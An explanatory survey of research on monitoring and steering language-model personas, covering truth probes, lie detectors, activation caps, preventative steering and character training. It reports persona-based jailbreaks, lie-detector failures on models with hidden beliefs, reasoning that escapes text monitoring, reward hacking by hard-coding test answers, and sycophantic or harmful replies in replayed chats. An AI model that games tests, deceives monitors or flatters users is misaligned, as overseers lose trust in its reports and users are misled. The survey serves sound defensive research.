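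Truth probes, which classify whether a model treats a statement as true, have a related problem. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the probes' readings also shifted toward "true". A lie detector based on such a probe could therefore fail to flag a model that affirms claims it normally rejects.

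Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. So although the probe's reading changed with the persona, the direction it read was not the main cause of the answers. Ghosh is confident about the effect in these models but less certain about the mechanism.

Other evidence suggests that playing a character does not always change the probe's reading much. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested 15 core historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. It compared false claims the historical figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", with false claims on similar topics that they would have rejected.

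Models given a persona through ordinary fine-tuning asserted the character's false beliefs, but the truth probe still rated those beliefs as mostly false. The Darwin persona largely withdrew its claim about the aether when the user objected. Emergent misalignment had a much larger effect. The probe rated false claims defending historical atrocities as considerably more true, and the models stood by their misaligned claims about half the time when challenged. The effect of character training was between these two.

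The two studies of truth probes are not fully consistent. Ghosh reports similar results with a light form of fine-tuning, so the distinction between prompting and training does not fully explain the discrepancy. Sturgeon and colleagues did find that the probe rated false claims the character would endorse as somewhat less false than those he would reject, however they produced the persona. They also warn that truth probes may partly track how plausible a statement sounds. Their results on emergent misalignment are more worrying for monitoring, because a detector designed for a model with fixed beliefs could fail if training has changed what the model treats as true.

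*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar weakness in lie detectors. It tested four detectors, including two activation probes. On 31 open-weight models given prompts with a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the researchers had verified in the models' written reasoning. A judge that read this reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5, but this was partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning.

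A monitor with a low miss rate on the default assistant may still miss more often in other personas, so the test set should include drifted, role-playing and fine-tuned versions of the model. The developer can also extract each trait vector under several personas and check how much the readings change. A low projection onto the Assistant Axis could then be a warning that the other readings are less reliable, although the axis needs the same testing.

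### Monitors in production

Despite these problems, developers have a growing reason to read activations. Most monitoring relies on the text a model writes, including its reasoning, and this text may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

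Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour during training and deployment. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for caution is that such tools, including the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, can produce false statements.

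AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's update, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Outsiders can do little to test activation monitors on Claude or GPT because they cannot read those models' activations. They can ask the models questions through the public interface, as Ding and colleagues did, and check whether behaviour changes. To learn whether an internal monitor would have detected the change, they need the developer to run that monitor on the same conversations and publish its false alarms and misses.

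## Steering the persona while the model runs

Steering can move a projection back into its normal range before the model generates its next token, whereas a monitor can only detect that it has left. The developer has to decide how large the change should be, which layers to apply it to, and whether to apply it all the time or only when the projection is outside that range.

### Adding, removing and capping

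Let **v** be a direction of length 1 and let $p = \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ be an activation's projection onto it. Work on personas mostly uses these operations:

$$\text{adding:}\quad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

$$\text{removing:}\quad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - p\,\mathbf{v}$$

$$\text{capping:}\quad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \max(0,\ \tau - p)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here α is the steering strength and τ is the minimum projection that the cap enforces. If τ is 5, a projection of 2 falls short by 3, so the cap adds 3**v**. A projection of 7 is above the minimum, so the cap adds nothing.

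| Operation | A projection of 2 becomes | A projection of 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 3**v** | 5 | 10 |
| Removing **v** | 0 | 0 |
| Capping at a minimum of 5 | 5 | 7 |

The formula works only if **v** has length 1. If its length were 2, the formula would raise a projection of 2 to 14, overshooting the minimum.

Adding a direction suits a developer who wants more or less of a trait in every answer, but it also shifts tokens that needed no change, like the one that went from 7 to 10. Removing a direction suits a feature whose absence corresponds to zero, and it can test whether the direction causes a behaviour. Earlier researchers changed how often models refuse requests by removing a single refusal direction. Removal would be a poor way to stabilise the assistant persona, since it would give the assistant and a ghost the same projection onto the Assistant Axis. Capping suits a persona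 that slips only occasionally.

### Setting the cap

Lu and colleagues first tested adding the Assistant Axis at a middle layer. They used 1,100 attack prompts, each of which gave the model a character likely to cooperate and then asked for something harmful. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a character. Adding the axis made harmful answers much less common. The models usually still engaged with the subject but redirected it to something harmless, and refusals rose only slightly.

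Pushing a model toward the assistant at every token may also make it less capable, which is why Anthropic says it developed the cap. The cap needs a threshold and a set of layers, and Lu and colleagues searched over both in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For the threshold, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections collected from the assistant and the model's many other characters. Capping had useful effects only when they applied it at several layers at once, so they tried blocks of 4 to 16 adjacent layers in Qwen and 8 to 24 in Llama, at various depths.

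They scored each combination on the attack prompts and on four capability benchmarks:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU Pro, 1,400 questions on general knowledge
- GSM8K, 1,000 maths problems
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence, which they included because they suspected that the cap might weaken "soft skills"

The best threshold was the 25th percentile in both models. The best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

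Lu and colleagues describe a cap at the 1st percentile as stricter than one at the 25th, which makes sense only if they count percentiles from the assistant's end of the axis. Anyone who repeats the work but counts from the other end would get a much weaker cap.

They also report that the 25th percentile is close to the default assistant's average projection. Anthropic describes the cap as intervening only when activations drift beyond the normal range, but a minimum equal to the average would raise about half of the assistant's ordinary activations. Most of these increases would be small. If the projections are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 4, the average increase is about 1.6 across all activations, including those the cap leaves unchanged.

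### What the cap achieved

These settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance, and a few other settings slightly improved some benchmark scores. Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Both figures are relative, so if attacks succeed 80% of the time without a cap, they would still succeed 32% of the time after a 60% reduction.

Lu and colleagues chose the settings on the same attack prompts and benchmarks that they used to report the results, so the 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. All the attacks worked by assigning the model a persona, and other kinds of attack may not move the model along the axis at all.

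In both models, capping along the first principal component of the role map reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis. The two directions had performed about equally well in other experiments, but the choice between them matters for capping.

The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, sending the same user messages to a capped model. In one, a user became convinced they were awakening an AI's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Uncapped Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped version hedged and nudged them toward healthier behaviour. In another, Qwen had promised an isolated user that it would be with them forever. With the cap, it still offered support but suggested contact with other people. Uncapped Llama had encouraged suicidal remarks, while the capped version treated them as signs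 of serious distress.

These case studies can't show how often capping helps. Lu and colleagues picked conversations that had ended badly, so the cap could hardly have made them worse. They also fixed the user's lines in advance, whereas a real user who got a more cautious answer might have calmed down or pushed harder.

A cap is not always needed to bring the assistant back. In a replay of an attack conversation, the user's first message told Qwen to play someone who trades in illegal information, and its projection dropped. As the user asked for ordinary explanations, the projection rose back into the assistant's range without any steering. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, whereas before it had consistently complied.

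Lu and colleagues capped every token, including the user's. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) replayed one of their conversations with Qwen and capped only the tokens the model wrote. This kept the replies near the assistant's end of the axis, while the projections on the user's tokens hardly changed. This small experiment suggests that the assistant persona may be active only while the model is writing, in which case a developer could leave the user's tokens uncapped.

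### Capping a narrower behaviour

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) later applied capping to a more specific problem, reward hacking, in which a model passes the test without doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding problems with deliberately corrupted tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. The model cheated 27% of the time.

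They built a direction by comparing sentences in which the model decided to cheat with sentences in which it declined to. Because they wanted less of this behaviour, their cap was a maximum:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \max(0,\ p - \tau)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

With a maximum of 5, a projection of 7 drops to 5 and a projection of 2 stays the same. Meek and colleagues call a maximum a *cap* and a minimum a *floor*, but the same word can mean opposite things in different papers. Meek and colleagues noticed that the projection was especially volatile shortly before the model cheated. A cap suits that pattern because it removes the peaks and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone.

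Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less, with no significant change in how many uncorrupted problems the model solved. Capping a single layer was enough, whereas Lu and colleagues had needed eight or more. Floors worked less well. The best result came from simply adding a vector that Meek and colleagues had trained to make honest completions more likely. This eliminated cheating in their test, and the share of ordinary problems solved rose from 75% to 82%. So the gentler operation isn't always better, and the choice of vector can matter more than the choice of formula.

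The directions also reduced reward hacking on questions unrelated to code, but only after the team had used 91 of 400 examples to set new thresholds. A threshold depends on the kind of text used to set it, so a developer who calibrates a cap on English chats should recheck it on coding sessions and on every other language the product supports.

### Strengths that vary by token

Prompts affect some tokens of an answer much more than others, as Heyman and Vandeputte found for sycophancy. Ordinary addition pushes every token equally. They built a version that imitates the prompt more closely:

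$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \alpha\,\lambda(\mathbf{h}_i)\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad \lambda(\mathbf{h}_i) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b).$$

The function λ sets how much to steer token *i* from the activation at that token. If α is 2, the activation doesn't change at a token with λ = 0 and moves by 3**v** at a token with λ = 1.5.

To train it, they prompted the model to show the trait and kept the coherent answers that did. They then ran each answer through the model twice, with and without that prompt, and adjusted **v**, **w** and *b* so that steering reproduced the prompted activations as closely as possible. This takes more work than subtracting two averages, and it requires a prompt that already produces the trait.

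The table gives average trait scores out of 100 for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of each method so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant strength, difference of means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant strength, trained to imitate the prompt | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
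| One layer, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant strength, trained to imitate the prompt | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength helps a good deal when only one layer is steered. When every layer is steered, it makes little difference, and constant strength did better on the smallest model. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute a constant push to the appropriate tokens. Most of the improvement over the standard method, which adds a difference of means at one layer, therefore comes from training the vectors and using all the layers. The standard method did far worse than a prompt on all three models.

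### Steering a few attention heads

Another way to limit the damage is to intervene in a smaller part of the network. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens and add their outputs to the residual stream. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspected that steering makes answers incoherent because the residual stream mixes the trait with so much unrelated information.

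Izawa and colleagues looked for where a trait enters the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trait vectors changed direction gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention layer, and then stayed stable. Within that layer, the researchers scored each head by the dot product between its contribution to the trait and the whole attention layer's contribution. The same three heads, which they call style modulation heads, scored highest for all six traits tested, including evil, sycophantic, humorous and passionate. When they switched off high-scoring heads in this layer and two other layers in Qwen, the model showed much less of the trait its prompt asked for, but its answers remained coherent. Switching off random heads had no such effect.

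Izawa and colleagues compared places to steer by measuring the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 out of 100 or higher. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, while steering the residual stream at the end of the layer scored 17.8. Across six traits, each strengthened and suppressed, steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama came from strengthening the harmful traits. The researchers conclude that harmful answers involve more than style.

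The method may be harder to apply to bigger models, because the similar heads the team found in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen were spread over several layers. In the same experiments, MMLU scores barely moved even when steered answers had become incoherent, so tests of caps that rely on similar benchmarks, such as MMLU Pro, may miss this kind of damage.

### Combining trait vectors

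A persona has many traits, so a developer may want to steer several at once. *PERSONA* does this with vectors for the two ends of each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, such as outgoing and solitary. Before each reply, the model reads the conversation and chooses a strength between −2 and 2 for each dimension. The software ignores strengths of 0.5 or less in either direction and adds up the rest:

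$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{combined}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

In one example, the model plays a food truck owner who gets a business proposal during a rush. It writes a composed reply without steering, but sounds frazzled when conscientiousness is turned down.

Simply adding vectors works as intended only if they hardly overlap. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the developer adds both at strength 2. Each projection then rises by 2 + 2(0.5) = 3, which is 50% more than intended. *PERSONA* tested one pair of traits by fixing "outgoing" at 1 and varying "compassionate" from −1 to 2. At the best layer, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while the extraversion score rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. This is good evidence that addition works for this pair, but other pairs overlap more. For example, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a positive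 similarity.

*Personality Vector* (2025) found signs of such interference in a related method that combines changes to a model's parameters instead of its activations. Its ten sets of changes had cosine similarities above 0.3, and combining five traits gave weaker control over each. Randomly dropping part of each set improved the result.

Some traits are also harder to steer. Steering at a strength of 2 raised the score for "careless" from 2.8 to 96.2 out of 100 and for "nervous" from 13.0 to 96.8, but for "self-interested" only from 7.7 to 20.8. *PERSONA* attributes the smaller increase to safety training, although that wouldn't explain why carelessness was so easy to induce. All these scores rate what the model writes, and the gambling experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues showed that a vector can change how a model describes itself without changing what it chooses to do.

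### Ready-made roles against sycophancy

Lu and colleagues published their role vectors, so others can steer with them without extracting their own. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether these vectors could replace one made specifically to reduce sycophancy. They built the specialised vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They compared it with the published vectors for the skeptic, the devil's advocate and the judge, subtracting the default assistant vector from each.

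The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. Kelkar and colleagues measured sycophancy as

$$\log P(\text{answer that agrees with the user}) - \log P(\text{other answer}).$$

Without steering, Gemma 2 27B averaged 1.01, which makes the agreeing answer roughly 2.7 times as likely as the other, and Qwen 3 32B averaged 3.00. The table shows how steering changed this measure and the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the agreeing answer.

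| Vector | Gemma, log ratio | Gemma, agreeing answers | Qwen, log ratio | Qwen, agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

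Kelkar and colleagues report that, measured by the log ratio, the three roles achieved on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. When agreeing answers are counted instead, the roles have a slightly larger effect than the purpose-built vector on Gemma, but only about 62% of its effect on Qwen. The judge role accounts for much of the difference between the two measures on Qwen, since it made Qwen less confident in agreeing answers without often changing which answer Qwen preferred.

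On Qwen, the effects of random vectors varied so much that the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, and the purpose-built vector did little better. Part of the apparent drop in Qwen's sycophancy may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. The Gemma result is more convincing because random vectors had little effect there.

The role vectors are also not entirely ready-made. Kelkar and colleagues still used sycophancy questions to choose the steering strength, and a role's name didn't reliably predict its vector's effect. Steering toward the scientist or the contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen they had to steer *away* from those roles to get the same effect. Steering Gemma toward agreeable roles such as the peacekeeper barely increased sycophancy.

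Less agreement did not bring more errors in a small check. Qwen steered toward the skeptic or the judge gave the correct fact on all 16 true and false claims, as it did unsteered. The main test is narrow, however. In one example, Gemma steered toward the skeptic wrote that it "must respectfully disagree" with the user, but its choice between the two answers did not change. The study also did not include the sycophancy vector of Chen and colleagues, so it doesn't show how ready-made roles compare with a trait vector.

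### When a prompt works better

A prompt is usually the right thing to try first. It needs no access to activations and no calibration, and anyone can read it to see what the model has been told. In several of these studies, prompting also worked about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues put a list of principles against reward hacking in the prompt, and cheating fell from 27% to 2%, about the same as with a cap. On a personality test with Llama-3-8B, prompts containing trait descriptions written by the model itself scored 9.43, compared with 9.60 for *PERSONA* and 9.61 for fine-tuning. A prompt that used a single adjective scored only 8.39, so comparing steering with such a simple prompt can make steering look much better than it is.

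Prompts are also better at exact instructions. A vector can push a model toward dividing its answer into sections, but a single direction can't specify three sections rather than two. Heyman and Vandeputte compared prompting and steering on a set of formatting instructions, some of which contained such details. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for their best steering method. When they left out the instructions with such details, their all-layer method beat prompting on three of four models.

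Steering has a clearer advantage when someone else can write part of the prompt. An attacker can add text that competes with the developer's instructions, but that text can't switch off a cap. Meek and colleagues warn that adversarial prompts may undo most of the benefit of their written principles. They also expect prompts to weaken in long sessions, as software summarises the early context or several agents receive conflicting instructions. Both concerns are reasonable, but Lu and colleagues' 60% figure compares capping with an unsteered model, so it doesn't show how well a good defensive prompt would have worked against the same attacks.

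Developers with access to the activations can combine formatting prompts with steering. Adding token-by-token steering at one layer to the prompts raised success on Gemma-2-9B from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral-7B, success rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

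## Shaping the persona during training

Runtime steering lasts only while the software that serves the model keeps changing the model's activations at every token, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave that step out. A change to the weights is part of the model, so it needs no extra step when the model runs. Lambert describes the goal of character training as a "stable base persona underneath every conversation".

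Developers also have reason to intervene during training to prevent bad traits. When they fine-tune a model to teach it a skill, flawed examples can also teach it a bad trait, as happens in emergent misalignment. Steering might suppress the trait in every later answer, but it would be better if the model never learned it.

A weight change is harder to adjust afterwards than a steering vector. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) recommends steering at run time where the software allows it, because a developer can recompute the vector whenever the model changes. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a layer and steering can each produce changes that the other cannot. Each layer adds an update F(x) to its input x. Fine-tuning the layer changes only F(x), while steering acts on the whole sum x + F(x).

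### Preventative steering

Developers can keep a bad trait out of a model's weights by adding the trait to its activations during training. Chen and colleagues call this method preventative steering, and *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) restates it. The developer builds a vector for the unwanted trait, adds it at one layer and every token while fine-tuning on the flawed data, and stops adding it once training ends.

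Suppose fitting the training answers requires a projection of 8 onto the "evil" vector, and the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's own projection to 8. If adding the vector during training supplies the missing 6, training doesn't need to raise the model's own projection, which is still 2 after the vector is removed. If the added vector supplies 9, the total is 11, so training lowers the model's own projection to −1 to bring the total back to 8.

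Grant and colleagues' measurements look like the last case, although real training changes many directions at once. Ordinary fine-tuning on evil answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's projection by 5.7, while fine-tuning with preventative steering lowered it by 7.0.

Preventative steering also changed the model's behaviour, cutting its evil rating from 34.3 to 1.3 out of 100 on moderately evil training data. On intensely evil data, it cut the rating from 91.7 to 33.3 at a steering strength of 2, and to 2.8 at a strength of 9. It also reduced the rating of an already evil model by 61 points compared with further training without the vector.

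Stronger preventative steering could also keep a model from learning much of a skill that the developer wants to teach it. When the researchers rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write 99.4% of its letters as capitals. With preventative steering at a strength of 2, the figure was 50.8%, and strengths of 3 or more blocked both the capitals and the evil behavior.

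Overshooting, as in the example with 9, explains the results at the strengths that worked best better than the common explanation that the vector "explains away" the trait, making the training answers less surprising to the model. The model's prediction error was lowest at a strength of 0.75 and had risen above its unsteered level by 2, yet protection kept improving.

To test this, Grant and colleagues changed the training signal without adding a vector. When they made the signal push activations away from "evil", the evil rating after one pass through the data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they only removed the part of the signal along the evil direction, the rating was still 89.6, so training can evidently produce the trait without that part of the signal.

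Preventative steering sometimes fails. It lowered hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B only from 99.3 to 86.0, and left Llama-3.1-8B with an evil rating of 55.8. A related method, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and removes it after training. On the same Llama model, it brought the evil rating down to 0.9. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the request reduces the pressure on the model to learn the behaviour as a general trait.

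### Why removing the trait can have a similar effect

Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite and removes the unwanted concept during training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works. The developer compares activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run and extracts the main directions of change. A person or a language model reads texts that strongly activate each direction and picks out those that represent the unwanted concept. The developer then fine-tunes again from the start, deleting these directions from the residual stream:

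$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - QQ^{\top}\mathbf{h},$$

where the columns of *Q* are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The deletion stops when training ends.

Adding a trait during fine-tuning can have similar results to removing it, because fine-tuning strengthens whatever reduces the prediction error. If the added vector already supplies the trait, learning more of it no longer reduces the error. If the software removes the trait's directions from the activations, learning the trait doesn't reduce the error either, because later layers never receive what the weights write in those directions.

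Ablation should differ from adding a vector in two other ways. With ablation, the training answers still show the trait, so the model can learn it through any direction the developer missed. Grant and colleagues' deletion experiment illustrates this risk but does not test it directly, because concept ablation removes several directions and changes the activations as well as the training signal. Ablation also does not counteract a trait the model already had, whereas a strong enough added vector does.

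Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine setups that each paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. The goal was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. On average, preventative steering offered a better trade-off than concept ablation, but the confidence intervals were wide and results varied a lot between setups. They had also adapted the ablation method by taking its directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait.

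Their own method replaces the vector with an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the bad trait. The adapter stays attached and frozen during fine-tuning, and the developer removes it afterwards. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the wanted ones.

### Vector-Steered Policy Optimization

A vector can also help put a *wanted* trait into the weights. Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only when the model shows it, and some behaviours hardly ever appear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use steering to make them appear more often. Their method, Vector-Steered Policy Optimization, dates from May 2026 and works as follows:

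1. Have a stronger model rewrite the target model's answers in two opposed versions, such as expert and elementary explanations. The researchers used 200 pairs per behaviour.
2. Subtract the average activations to get a vector, choose the layer where it is strongest, and scale it to a standard length.
3. For each training question, generate a group of answers at different steering strengths, for instance −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3.
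4. Give each answer a reward for being correct, plus a bonus proportional to its steering strength: $r = r_{\text{correct}} + w\alpha$.
5. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. Then update the *unsteered* model to make answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, *w* is 1, and the answers at −0.3, 0 and 0.15 are correct. From the lowest strength to the highest, the five rewards are 0.7, −0.15, 1, 1.15 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.47. The correct answer at 0.15 gets the highest score, about 1.2. The answer at 0.3 shows more of the wanted behaviour but is wrong, so it scores about −0.6.

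Preventative steering and Zhang and colleagues' method both add a vector that points toward a trait, but they have opposite effects on the weights. Preventative steering applies the vector while computing each weight update, so the weights don't need to supply the trait and training keeps it out of them. Zhang and colleagues use the vector only to generate answers, then train the unsteered model to produce those answers, which puts the trait into the weights.

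The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how expert the explanations sounded, and the researchers trained separate models for expert and elementary explanations.

| Method | Expert model: level | Expert model: accuracy | Elementary model: level | Elementary model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.3 | 44.0% | 26.3 | 44.0% |
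| Imitating a stronger model's answers | 45.0 | 66.3% | 21.4 | 64.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with a style reward | 30.6 | 63.5% | 25.8 | 60.1% |
| Vector-Steered Policy Optimization | 64.3 | 75.4% | 12.4 | 73.7% |

Much of the gain in accuracy over the original model comes from training on the task at all, so the other trained models are the better comparison. On a maths benchmark, the expert model's advantage in style was much smaller. It scored 46.1 for style, against 43.1 for the imitation model, though its accuracy was 83.6% against 74.0%.

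The test closest to a persona trait measured whether the model still answered correctly when the user made misleading statements. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 64.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning did less well because many groups of answers contained no correct answer to reward.

The bonus depends on the steering strength, not on the answer's content. This removes the need to judge the style of every answer, but if the vector represents something other than the intended behaviour, training will reward that instead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the vector. They found that the original expert vector still made later versions of the model sound more expert, even after training had changed the weights.

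### Open character training

Character training starts from a written description instead of a vector. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), an open version of the method, uses a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". The researchers wrote constitutions for eleven personas, including humorous, loving and deliberately misaligned ones, and trained three models with up to 8 billion parameters.

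In the first stage of training, a stronger model answers questions with the constitution in its prompt, while the model being trained answers without it. Training then makes the stronger model's answers more likely and the other model's answers less likely. In the second stage, the partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and then trains on this text.

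The second stage made the character more stable. To test this, the researchers showed the trained model an ordinary assistant-style answer from the original model and asked it to "tell me more". A classifier then tried to identify the intended persona from the reply. Adding the second stage raised the classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen.

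Maiya and colleagues had each model silently choose one of two traits and adopt it while answering, so that they didn't have to rely on what models say about themselves. A judge guessed which trait the model had chosen, and 25,000 such answers gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Traits opposed to the constitution also fell in the rankings, although the constitution didn't mention them.

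These results have two weaknesses. First, GLM 4.5 Air, the model that taught the personas, also judged the trait choices and the coherence of the answers, so its judgements may have been biased towards its own style. Second, Maiya and colleagues report no loss of capability except with the misaligned persona, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one, drops too large to be noise. *Side Effects of Character Training* also found that most character-trained models acquire the intended values but change in other ways.

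Maiya and colleagues measured only behaviour. Internal measurements could help developers detect unwanted changes earlier. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far training data shifted a model's activations along a trait vector. Data written in an evil character shifted them further than incorrect advice did, and the model trained on it later showed more of the trait. A developer could screen a constitution's training data in the same way, including for traits that nobody meant to change. Projections onto trait vectors could also help tell whether two models that sound equally kind have changed in similar ways internally. But this evidence comes from harmful data, and it doesn't establish that internal measurements would improve character training.

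### Predicting how far a persona spreads

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether they could predict how much fine-tuning on one subject changes a model's behaviour on others. They trained an unsafe persona on bad advice about medicine or extreme sports, and a sycophantic persona on legal or medical questions. They then measured how often each persona appeared in the training subject and in other subjects such as cooking, cybersecurity and finance. They used five models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and many training settings.

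If *p* is the share of answers that show the persona, the two rates roughly follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With *a* = −0.6 and *b* = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 50% of the time. If training reduced the first rate to 50%, the second would fall to about 27%.

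For full-model training, the line explained at least 90% of the variance in 14 pairs of subjects when the researchers fitted all five models together. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. The method also needs earlier measurements on the same pair of subjects, so developers can't use it to anticipate problems with an untested subject.

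Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved models along the line relating how often the persona appeared in the trained subject to how often it appeared in new ones. Models that spread the persona less did so because they had learned it less. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers did change the slope, which was 0.37 from medicine to do-it-yourself advice, compared with 0.63 when training only the first three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the persona appeared about as often in new subjects as in the trained one.

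Steering did not show the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering works best at middle layers, but the slope had no consistent trend with depth. The best layer for steering is therefore a poor guide to which layers to train. This comparison covers one model, and the slopes were noisy where steering had little effect.

Later-layer training may also limit the spread of good behaviour. Riché and colleagues warn that methods which restrict generalisation indiscriminately look better than they are in experiments that treat all spread as bad. A developer would want to test later-layer training on data that contains both a wanted and an unwanted trait.

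### What to measure, and how a trait can return

Before training, the developer needs baseline rates for the unwanted trait, for other traits and for the skill being taught. The developer can also test a preventative vector on a few hundred training examples to see whether it reverses the push toward the trait. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, this check correctly predicted that an "evil" vector would protect against sycophancy but a "sycophantic" vector would not protect against evil. But a vector can pass this check and still give little protection, as the hallucination vector did in Qwen2.5-7B.

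During training, it makes sense to test saved copies of the model with the added vector switched off, because the model's projection otherwise includes the vector's own contribution. Regular tests are also useful because the trait can develop at different times. With preventative steering, the evil rating rose early and then levelled off, while with inoculation prompting it kept rising gradually.

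After training, developers can use the same trait vector to compare the model with the original. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors extracted after only 0.22% of OLMo-3's pre-training still steered the finished assistant, so a direction can survive much of training. But a normal projection does not prove that a trait is gone. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* examined steering that developers had written permanently into the weights. Later fine-tuning sometimes restored much of the original behaviour while reversing at most 0.79% of the edit. The behaviour had probably returned through a different mechanism, which the old vector might not detect, so developers should repeat the behavioural tests after every round of fine-tuning.

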